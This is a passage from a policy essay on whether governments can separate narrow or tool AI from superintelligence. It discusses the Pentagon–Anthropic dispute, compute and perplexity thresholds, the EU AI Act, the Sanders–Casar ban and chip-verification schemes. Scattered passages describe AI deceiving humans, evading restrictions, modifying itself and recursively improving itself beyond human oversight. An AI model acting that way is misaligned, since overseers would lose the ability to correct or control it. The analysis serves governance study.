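The world's richest military came to depend on a general-purpose model, which suggests that a state may not be able to get everything it needs from narrow AI. *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Bloomberg Government, March 2026) reported that Anthropic had until recently supplied the only AI system that worked in the Pentagon's classified cloud. The armed forces used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*), whereas a narrow system could have done only one of those jobs.

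The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over who decides how the military may use such a model. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, cites senior officials who said Anthropic had presented 25 pages of restrictions. After months of argument, two remained, which barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei, however, wrote that neither use had ever been part of the company's contracts and that it had never objected to a particular operation.

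In January Hegseth had ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him three days to accept the term. Hegseth argued that Raytheon does not tell the government where to fire its missiles, and that an AI company should not either. Amodei refused two days later. He thought that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's models were too unreliable for them. He objected to surveillance because AI could combine records that the government buys legally, such as people's movements and web browsing, into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

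President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported that Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company and set six months for a handover to another supplier. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". Amodei had already pointed out that the Pentagon was also threatening to use emergency powers to make Anthropic remove its safeguards, and that this threat implied Claude was essential to national security.

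Events over the next few months supported him on that point. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, and the Pentagon found that it had just banned what might be the most powerful cyberweapon in history. "Panic set in," a former official told the Times. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department agency that intercepts foreign communications, was already using the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Senior NSA officials argued that repairing weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be much harder without it. The agency was also testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks, and another former official said that stopping would have been "unilateral disarmament". By June about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, according to a press report relayed in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report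 claims* (Ferreira, 2026).

The government kept changing its mind. In June it cut off all foreigners from Mythos, including some of the engineers who had developed it, and lifted the ban two weeks later without explanation. DiMolfetta (2026) reported that month in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that even some NSA staff could no longer use the model. In mid-July the Air Force ordered many of the country's biggest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from all software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. Within a month it told them to "stand by" and not to remove anything for now. A Pentagon official insisted that the pause was temporary and that the order to purge Anthropic from the department was absolute.

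The courts also disagreed. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon's decision was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national-security risk (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*). Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, and in November Morse expected that the full court would probably rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

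The Pentagon took longer than planned to remove Claude. In September, its technology chief said that 90% of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). In October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, and that removal was delayed because so many systems contained it (cited in a Korean article, 정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

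The Pentagon's choice of replacements is the part of this story that matters most for premise 3. It turned to Google, OpenAI and xAI, which also sell general-purpose models. Even the NSA, which wanted Mythos for the fairly narrow job of finding flaws, considered a general-purpose model the best tool available. If premise 3 meant that armed forces can compete using only AI that is narrow in the strict sense, it would already be out of date.

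Supporters of the separation can argue instead for tool AI, which includes general-purpose models as long as people make the important decisions. None of Claude's work for the Pentagon required superintelligence. The dispute also suggests that a supplier can allow some uses of a model and exclude others, since according to Amodei the two exclusions had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. On this view, the Pentagon can buy today's general-purpose models without helping to build anything that might escape human control.

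That reply works for the models already on sale but less well for their successors. The companies that sell to the Pentagon are trying to build AGI, and Pentagon contracts help fund the attempt. The Pentagon also wants each new model immediately, and recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of the model's commercial release. A state could stop upgrading at some level of capability. But officials called the loss of one model unilateral disarmament when the United States was still ahead, and they would probably object more strongly if China had a better model.

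### Shared chips, data centres and engineers

Supporters of premise 3 also have to explain how a state can acquire the means to run powerful tools without acquiring the means to create a superintelligence. The same Nvidia chip can train a protein predictor, answer a farmer's questions or help train the next leading model.

A data centre that runs AI models could easily switch to training them, as a rough calculation with Aguirre's figures shows. He estimates that a general-purpose model needs at least 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second to produce text about as fast as a person thinks. A data centre that handled a million conversations at once would need 10²¹ operations per second. Training a leading model of early 2025 took up to 10²⁶ operations in total, so the same data centre could in theory do it in 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours. In practice the chips would lose time exchanging data,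 but even if training took ten times as long, it would take less than two weeks. A country that builds data centres only to give its citizens good chatbots could therefore also use them to train new models.

For the same reason, export controls on chips restrict both kinds of AI. An exporter can count the chips it ships but cannot see what the buyer does with them. If the United States withholds chips to slow a Chinese superintelligence, it also withholds them from Chinese hospitals, car makers and weapons designers. Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that the United States wants to hold back their whole economy, particularly when supporters of the controls also say they want a military lead. This makes it harder for the United States to persuade them that it objects only to superintelligence.

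American policy has made that message even less credible. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling one of the last AI chips it could offer in China. In July, after Trump met Nvidia's chief executive, it allowed the sales in return for a share of the revenue. It also revoked a Biden-era rule that let only close allies buy the most powerful chips freely, and officials have not agreed on a replacement. Some American companies concluded that they could now sell advanced chips to Chinese firms operating outside China. Chris McGuire, who worked on these issues in the Biden administration, told the Times that the policy was "incoherent".

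A lead in chips also doesn't guarantee an equal lead in models. China's best models are only about half a year behind, although American experts cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer think it is probably years behind in making advanced chips. Newer models don't always need the newest chips. American intelligence agencies lacked enough of Nvidia's latest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, but Mythos also ran on older hardware, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. This doesn't prove that the controls failed, since without them China might have caught up, but a state can't rely on them to stop one kind of AI without also hindering the other.

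The best reply to this objection is that many narrow systems take far less computation to train than the largest general models. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 cores of its specialised chips for about 11 days, as Jumper, Evans and colleagues reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021). This took at most about 10²² operations, whereas GPT-4 took at least 2,000 times as many. Many of the best systems for recognising speech, generating images or modelling scientific problems are similarly small. A limit on the largest training runs would not affect them, and *Keep The Future Human* predicts that an industry of smaller, more specialised models would still buy huge numbers of chips.

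Such a limit would be more precise than an export ban, but someone would have to monitor chips after they are sold. Aguirre suggests building security features into AI chips, much like those in modern phones, so that their makers could restrict what large groups of them do together. He thinks this is feasible because only a handful of companies make the hardware. The limit would work best for training narrow models. It would be harder to apply to a data centre that legitimately serves millions of users, because the operator needs a lot of computing power for that work and could divert some of it.

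No comparable device exists to limit how engineers use their knowledge. Someone who learns to make a factory's AI agent more reliable can use the same knowledge at a company trying to build superintelligence. Governments have a similar problem with chemists, who could make nerve agents instead of pesticides, and they deal with it through laws and inspections rather than by reducing the number of chemists.

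### Why tools tend to become agents

In 2012 the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky suggested that developers might avoid the dangers of advanced AI by building tools that only give advice. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the owners of such tools have strong reasons to let them act.

Branwen argues that an AI that can act has an economic and a technical advantage over a tool that only gives advice. An AI that recommends share trades has to wait for a person to approve them, while a rival's AI that trades by itself is faster and needs fewer staff. An AI that can act can also choose which data to learn from, which experiment to try next and how long to work on a problem, so it can become better than a passive system even at giving advice. If Branwen is right, a state that insists on tools will have AI that is slower to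 act and less intelligent.

Finding software flaws illustrates both reasons. A model that can run a program as well as read its code can rule out some false leads itself, instead of leaving an engineer to check them all. Radio jamming gives armies a further reason to let drones act alone. AI companies have followed the same incentives and informally called 2025 the "year of the agent".

But an agent is more useful than a tool only if it is reliable enough. Amodei refused to supply Claude for fully autonomous weapons because it was not, and none of the leading models that Hong tested on real tasks met Epoch's standard for an employee. Societies also keep people in charge of some work that machines could do alone. Airliners can land themselves, but regulators still require two pilots on passenger jets because a crash would be so disastrous. Such rules can withstand commercial pressure for decades,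 but they are harder to keep in an arms race, where an army that waits for human decisions may lose to a faster one.

Aguirre proposes allowing some autonomy within limits that engineers can prove will hold. For instance, they might prove that people can always shut a program down. Engineers can do this today for short programs and simple properties, and AI may soon help them with longer programs. Aguirre calls the plan "very ambitious". Asked whether society can manage powerful tools of this kind, he answers with "a clear...maybe". That uncertainty leaves a large gap in the case for premise 3.

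The shift from tool to agent matters most in AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is far from independent, and a project that Claude "led" may still have relied on people for its best ideas. Even if the true figure were half as high, the change in six months would be large.

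AI products are also hard to separate from AI research. An agent that writes logistics software for an army needs to plan, write code, run it and fix what goes wrong, and an agent that does AI research needs the same skills. A developer could hardly remove the ability to do research without damaging the ability to write software, so a government would have to restrict what the developer does with its agents instead. It helps that research on the most advanced models takes place in a few companies with enormous data centres. But the restriction would be hard to enforce, because an inspector would have to distinguish an agent that repairs a company's billing software from one that improves its next model.

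Premise 3 therefore holds only in a weaker form. A state can get most of the military and economic benefits now available without building superintelligence, but not just by buying products that count as narrow. It also has to limit how much autonomy it gives general-purpose models, keep its suppliers from using them freely for AI research, and stop at some level of capability even when the next level would be useful. As models improve, a state will give up more by stopping, particularly if a rival continues.

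### How to measure the line

A state that wants to stop at a certain level of capability needs a way to tell when a model has reached it. The simplest candidate is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Aguirre put this at 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ for the leading models of early 2025. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts, and an inspector can roughly check it from the number of chips and how long they run. For a given design, more compute also reliably improves a model's scores on well-defined measures, although nobody can predict exactly which new abilities will appear.

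The figure becomes less informative as better data and methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. It also leaves out the compute a model uses after training to work through a problem at length. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 probably used 10²¹ to 10²² operations on each question in ARC-AGI, a puzzle test whose questions take a competent person 10 to 100 seconds. DeepMind needed about as many operations to train AlphaFold 2. Aguirre therefore wants to cap the compute for running models as well as for training them. Even with both caps, compute would be a better guide to which models to examine than to which are dangerous.

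Dangerous-capability tests directly measure how well a model performs a harmful task in a controlled setting, such as breaking into a copy of a secure network. In August 2026 the Trump administration told the largest developers that it would review new models for their ability to help make biological weapons, or to break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. Such a test could identify a model like Mythos, whose hacking skill would be hard to predict from its training compute alone.

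However, it is easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one. If testers fail to get a working attack out of a model, a user with better instructions or better software may still succeed a month later. The model also has to exist before anyone can test it, and by then a spy could steal it. The American review also exempts open models, including many of China's, which users can download and alter. One executive complained to the Times that open models can be just as dangerous.

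Such tests also sort models by the harm they can do, which differs from how close they are to superintelligence. A narrow model that designs viruses might fail the review, while an agent that is good at everything except weapons and hacking might pass. That may be the right result for public safety, but a government that wants to know whether its companies are approaching superintelligence needs a broader measure.

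On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity as the measure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

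Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one word at a time (strictly, one word or piece of a word) and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Testers record the probability *p* that it gave to each word that actually came next. For *n* words, the perplexity is

(1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the correct words in a three-word passage. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

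Predicting text takes knowledge of its subject, so the next line of a chemistry paper is much easier to predict for someone who knows chemistry. Aguirre makes a similar point when he explains why language models are not narrow, even though their developers first train them on a single task. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is also a single number that changes gradually as models improve. A limit based on perplexity would not cover AlphaGo or target recognisers, because they do not predict text. That fits the argument that narrow AI can be separated from general AI, but the limit would also miss a dangerous system that does not predict text.

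Comparing models with humans is difficult too. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found that people predicted the next token less well than even a small version of GPT-3, which nobody would call superhuman in general. Companies therefore could not simply set the limit at the human score, and would have to pick a number and use other evidence to decide what a model with that score can do.

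Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan has a commercial interest in how a rival's rules would affect Anthropic. He also knows the subject unusually well, since he led the 2020 study that showed how steadily models' predictions improve with more compute.

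His most worrying objection is that a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, such as repairing a program, and receives a reward when it succeeds. The model can become much better at carrying out long tasks by itself without predicting ordinary text any better. A company at the perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more autonomous without improving their perplexity scores.

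## Proposals to govern the two separately

Besides a reliable measure of capability, governments need a law that sets out who must do what when a system reaches the threshold, and a way to catch people who break it. Premise 4 is that governments can write and enforce such a law without giving up the military and economic AI they want.

### Why the two might need different rules

Hospitals use chest-scan software for one purpose. Its main danger, a missed tumour, is well known, and the patient knows whom to sue. Medical device regulators can require trials before the software is sold, collect error reports afterwards and withdraw it if it misses too much. Banking supervisors can do much the same with software that scores loan applications.

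The laws of war already apply to armed forces, whatever weapon they use. Commanders must distinguish fighters from civilians, take precautions, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military gain. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires its members to check whether a new weapon is lawful before they adopt it. Enforcement is often poor, and the Pentagon still has not published its findings on the Minab school. But poor enforcement is an old problem that rules on superintelligence would not solve.

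Regulators learn largely from failure. Flying became safe because investigators studied crashes and aviation authorities changed the rules. Supporters of governing the two separately think this method would not work for superintelligence, because after a loss of control people might be unable to change anything. They therefore want limits before anyone builds it. They also want an agreement between states, since a system that escapes control in one country would endanger the others.

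States have previously banned one use of a technology before any army had adopted it widely. In 1995 they agreed to outlaw laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, but kept the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs. Blinding soldiers offered little military advantage, though. Superintelligence would offer much more, so a ban on it would be harder to maintain.

General-purpose models fit neither regime well, because their uses are too varied for a single regulator and most of them are nowhere near superintelligence. Aguirre would tighten the rules as a system combines more of three properties: autonomy, generality and capability. A system strong in only one would face little beyond ordinary law. The developer of a system strong in all three would need approval before building it, and would be liable for any harm even without negligence. This adds a middle regime, which is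 where most of the difficulty lies.

### Four attempts to draw the line

One law in force, one petition, one American bill and one set of UN talks cover different parts of this territory.

| | Scope | Definition | Trigger | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | Civilian uses such as hiring and credit scoring | A list of uses and products | Sale or use in the EU | National authorities, with fines |
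| EU AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | The most capable models on the EU market | "High-impact capabilities" | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | European Commission, with fines and recalls |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developers everywhere | AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | Any attempt to develop it | None specified |
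| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developers and owners in the US | Two definitions of superintelligence, plus a list of "precursor" traits | Any one trait, or 10²⁵ training operations for the pause | A new federal department, with prison terms |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Weapons that choose and attack targets without a person | Still under negotiation | Still under negotiation | Still under negotiation |

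### The EU AI Act's two tracks

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes closest to two regimes. Its first track regulates AI systems according to their use. A company that sells software for sorting job applications will have to train it on suitable data, keep logs, document how it works and design it so that a person can overrule or stop it. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for most listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

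The second track applies to the model itself, regardless of how customers use it. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, meaning one that could spread across the EU's economy and society. The developer then has to test the model, try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the Commission can add models that used less compute. The threshold therefore starts an examination without deciding the result, which is reasonable because training compute is only a rough guide to risk.

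EU legislators considered loss of control when they wrote the AI Act. Its preamble mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. Under the 2025 code of practice, developers must always assess four risks: loss of control, large-scale manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

But a superintelligence project could avoid the second track in two ways. First, the Act does not apply to systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, because EU member states keep responsibility for their own security. It would not cover a model that a defence ministry builds for itself, though it still covers a commercial model that an army also buys. Second, most duties depend on a model being put on the market. The preamble suggests that purely internal use does not count as this unless it is essential to a product for others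 or affects people's rights. A company that kept its best model in-house to do AI research could claim this exception, although a regulator might answer that the research is essential to the company's products.

The Act is good evidence that legislators can write one set of duties for uses and another for general-purpose models, but much weaker evidence that they can separate tool AI from superintelligence. The second set of duties begins at roughly the scale of GPT-4, a model from 2023, and the Act sets no higher threshold at which development must stop.

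### A prohibition with two conditions

The Statement on Superintelligence asks developers to stop but does not say who would enforce the prohibition. It also does not say how anyone would determine whether its two conditions for lifting the prohibition, scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, had been met. For climate change, governments set up a panel that reviews the research and agrees on a summary. A similar panel could report on superintelligence, but its members would have no working example to study, and many of the leading experts work for companies that want to build it.

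Public support is even harder to define across borders. If most Americans approved of superintelligence and most Europeans did not, Americans might consider the condition met, but Europeans would still bear the risk. The petition's vagueness on this point probably helped it attract signatories who agree on little else, but a treaty would have to specify whose support counts.

The conditions make the prohibition a moratorium of unknown length. Politicians sometimes use the Statement to support restrictions broader than the one it proposes. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of another American bill, quotes both conditions in support of a halt to new AI data centres. Such a halt would restrict chatbots, factory software and drug research as well as superintelligence.

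### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most detailed American proposal on 23 September 2026. Their ban would be permanent, unlike the Statement's. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in January unless the sponsors reintroduce it.

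The bill has two definitions of superintelligence, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The first covers any system that outdoes people at most kinds of mental work. The second covers any system that could plan and achieve humanity's destruction or loss of power. The sponsors seem to have narrowed the first definition while drafting. In an earlier outline, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar included systems that merely "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. That wording would also have banned AGI, and perhaps some current chatbots.

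Aguirre's complaint about "human-level" applies even to the narrower definition, since it doesn't specify which humans. A 2026 chatbot scores higher than an average adult on most written exams but may fall well short of the leading expert in each field.

A second layer of the bill bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe five:

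- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
- getting round restrictions to hack into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The third layer is a pause on systems that took 10²⁵ or more operations to train. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and they would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. Penalties would go up to 20 years in prison.

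The EU and the American sponsors chose the same threshold, but crossing it leads to tests in Europe and would lead to a halt in the United States.

### Would it outlaw today's AI?

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use because of what later AI might do. Under the bill, it would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of the listed traits, even inside a company. The sponsors said in September that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that account, the best models on the market have at least two of the banned traits.

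The evidence on AI research mostly supports Reason. Under Anthropic's safety policy, acceleration is "dramatic" once AI makes the company's progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently" reach that threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report on the company as showing that it already has. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. A prosecutor could easily argue that this is great acceleration.

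Reason's argument is weaker on the word "automate", which it says current models plainly satisfy. The bill refers to automating "the process" of research. Narayanan distinguishes between delegating a task to AI, automating it, and automating the whole process, and points out that the highest level of automation in Anthropic's own figures is still zero. A defence lawyer could use that distinction, but would still have to address the other half of the phrase.

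The remaining traits pose a different problem because some narrow AI has them. Pluribus, a 2019 program that can only play poker, beat professionals partly by bluffing, a form of deception. The drug-discovery model that proposed the nerve agent VX could help design chemical weapons. Neither system is a step towards superintelligence. A court might exempt them because the traits must be ones that "could lead to" superintelligence, or it might decide that Congress had already settled that question by listing the traits.

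Prison terms make this uncertainty more serious. The penalties cover reckless violations, and recklessness usually means knowing of a substantial risk and going ahead anyway. Testers can't prove that a model lacks an ability, so almost any developer of a large model knows there is some risk that it has one of the six. The ban on possession could even apply to a firm that had downloaded an open model.

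Reason's objection therefore holds against the bill's second layer. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and mentioned medical breakthroughs, and he is right that a protein predictor is far below the threshold for the pause. But the general-purpose models that hospitals, factories and the Pentagon now use would probably be illegal. If every model worth chartering had a banned trait, the charters would also have little to cover. The sponsors may welcome a halt to frontier development, but then the bill restrains much more than superintelligence, and a country that passed it could not compete in the way that advocates of separation promise.

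Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who usually criticizes the AI industry, also opposes the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, written before the sponsors released the full text, Marcus (2026) supports a federal AI agency and could accept a pause lasting years, but not a permanent ban that only the United States observes. The sponsors reply that a ban in the United States would be a first step. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says the country would also seek agreements to stop superintelligence anywhere in the world. Casar adds that no other industry gets to set its own tolerance for risk.

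In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI that then does the same. He thought some Republicans might support it. But when asked how it would work, he referred to the larger bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

Diplomats have spent 13 years on autonomous weapons, a military application that does not need superintelligence. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drawing up international rules for these weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to produce a text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement,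 and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

The talks on autonomous weapons concern what a weapon does, not how intelligent it is. The usual working definition of an autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks a target without human intervention. A cheap drone that hunts for anything shaped like a tank meets this definition, but a general-purpose model that plans a whole campaign does not, as long as an officer approves each strike. Diplomats can therefore negotiate without settling the arguments about AGI, which is an advantage of governing the two separately.

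The International Committee of the Red Cross, which oversees the laws of war, proposed in 2021 to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently predict. It would limit the types of target, area and duration of use for other autonomous weapons, and require human supervision. For example, an autonomous air-defence gun on a ship could still fire at incoming missiles, but an autonomous drone could not search a town for men with rifles.

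Compliance would be hard to check even for autonomous weapons, because a software update could let a drone that used to wait for a pilot's approval choose its own targets. Inspectors could ask for logs of past attacks, but an army at war would be reluctant to hand them over. If states struggle to agree on a weapon that exists and that they can describe, agreeing on superintelligence will not be easy. But the difficulty may come more from states' motives than from definitions. Autonomous weapons are useful to the states that own them, whereas a state that accepts premise 2 doesn't expect superintelligence to be useful to anyone.

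### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor would not give superintelligence its own legal category because, in their view, a law aimed at intelligence would regulate the wrong thing. In *AI as Normal Technology* they argue that what matters for safety is power, meaning the ability to change the world, and that intelligence does not automatically bring power. People decide what a system may do, and they can limit its access to money, machines and networks however well it reasons.

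They also doubt that harm can be traced to a model. A model can be asked to write a persuasive email without any information about whether it will be used for marketing or to steal passwords. An email provider that scans for suspicious links is more likely to stop the theft. They therefore prefer resilience, which means many defences outside the model, such as secure software, fraud controls and screening of orders for dangerous biological materials. They think restricting powerful models to a few organisations would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power. If everyone depended on a few approved models, one flaw could affect everyone.

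Their position has moved a little closer to the other side. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and they expect people and organisations to set the pace of change. They want governments to reform institutions, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence.

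Supporters of a prohibition can reply that if the three are right, a law against something nobody can build would do very little harm, and if they are wrong, it might prevent a catastrophe. This argument holds for the Statement, which targets only superintelligence, but not for the Sanders-Casar bill, because a ban on precursors imposes burdens today whether or not superintelligence is possible. Supporters of a rule therefore need stronger evidence of the danger the closer the rule comes to restricting existing systems.

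Supporters also reply that resilience would come too late if automating AI research compressed years of progress into months, since banks and hospitals need years to build new defences. GovAI notes that only thousands of people now do frontier AI research, and that automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more. Narayanan answers that progress probably won't speed up that much. Many software teams now let AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much better their products have become. He expects the same in research, where people will keep the work that is too vague to hand over.

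Narayanan makes an exception, however, for a closed loop in which AI builds its successors by itself. He thinks people stay in control as long as they oversee the process at enough points, and that such a loop could end this control. He calls it a more important and more tractable target for regulation than superintelligence, compute thresholds or thresholds of harm. Casar wants something close to this from a skinny bill, although the two disagree about how near the danger is.

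The law might require named employees to approve each large training run, each change to a model's goals and each new research programme that AI proposes. AI could still write the code and run the experiments. Such a rule looks more promising than a definition of superintelligence because it covers company conduct that an inspector can ask about. But tired or hurried employees may approve whatever the AI suggests, as operators of targeting systems may, so a regulator would have to check how often employees refuse.

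### The worry about present harms

Other critics focus less on whether superintelligence is possible than on the present harms it draws attention away from. In March 2023, after thousands of people signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors published a reply. They argued that the letter dwelt on imaginary dangers while companies were already exploiting workers, taking data without permission and filling the internet with synthetic text. Narrow AI can do immediate harm, for example by wrongly denying a benefit to someone with little political influence.

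The best available evidence suggests that the public can worry about both AI catastrophe and immediate harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Those who read about AI as a threat to humanity became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about bias or misinformation, and they still worried more about immediate harms.

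The experiments do not settle the matter, because legislators' time is more limited than the public's sympathy. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk uses, which deal mostly with present harms, while its duties for the largest models have applied since August 2025. Critics had feared this outcome, but the main reasons for the delay were unfinished technical standards and companies' complaints about the burden, not a preoccupation with superintelligence. Separate regimes may even protect the rules on present harms, because a labour inspector who handles hiring software does not have to wait for experts to agree about AGI.

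### How rival states could check each other

A domestic ban needs inspectors, and an agreement between the United States and China needs inspectors whom both sides trust. Democratic Representative Ro Khanna called in September for a deal with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", Roll Call reported. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did have inspections, because the Soviets could still build a permitted missile that closely resembled a banned one. American inspectors stayed at the factory gates and X-rayed the containers that came out, which let them check for banned missiles while learning little else.

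Inspectors could monitor the development of superintelligence at data centres, much as they would monitor missile production at factories. They could begin by counting chips. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips, so inspectors could compare those companies' sales records with what each state declares. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because they use as much electricity as a city and are visible from space.

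The draft *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would bring any group of more than about 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a monitored facility and ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The chip limit would help enforce the training limit. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 16 chips running continuously would need roughly two years to reach the banned total, and anyone who wanted to cheat faster would need more chips, which would be easier to find. The training limit is about a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4, so the draft would stop companies from training new models on the scale of those they already sell.

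Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check what chips are used for, which counting them does not reveal. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training. The owner would later give a full account of its training runs to inspectors, who would repeat small, randomly chosen parts to see whether the results matched the fingerprints. If the owner left out a large run, some fingerprints would match nothing in the account. The inspectors would have to trust the chips' records. The owner would also have to trust the inspectors with its methods, though it could perhaps reduce the risk by letting them work only on sealed computers inside the data centre.

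Such checks work best for finding large training runs. They would be less useful against a new method that needs far fewer chips, or against AI agents that do forbidden research in a data centre permitted to serve ordinary customers. In these cases, states would have to rely more on their own spies, staff interviews and protection for whistleblowers.

Military data centres are the hardest case for premise 4. A state that competes in military AI will want to hide its targeting systems from its rival, yet the rival needs to know that the same chips are not training a superintelligence. If the agreement exempts military sites, as the EU AI Act exempts military systems, either side could train a superintelligence there. If it includes them, both militaries have to let foreign inspectors near their most secret computers.

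A compromise might let each army keep its chips in small groups with slow connections between them. The groups could run targeting software and even large models, but would be poor at training a new large model together. Inspectors could check the cables without reading the data they carry. Engineers are getting better at training models over slow connections, so the permitted connection speed would have to fall over time.

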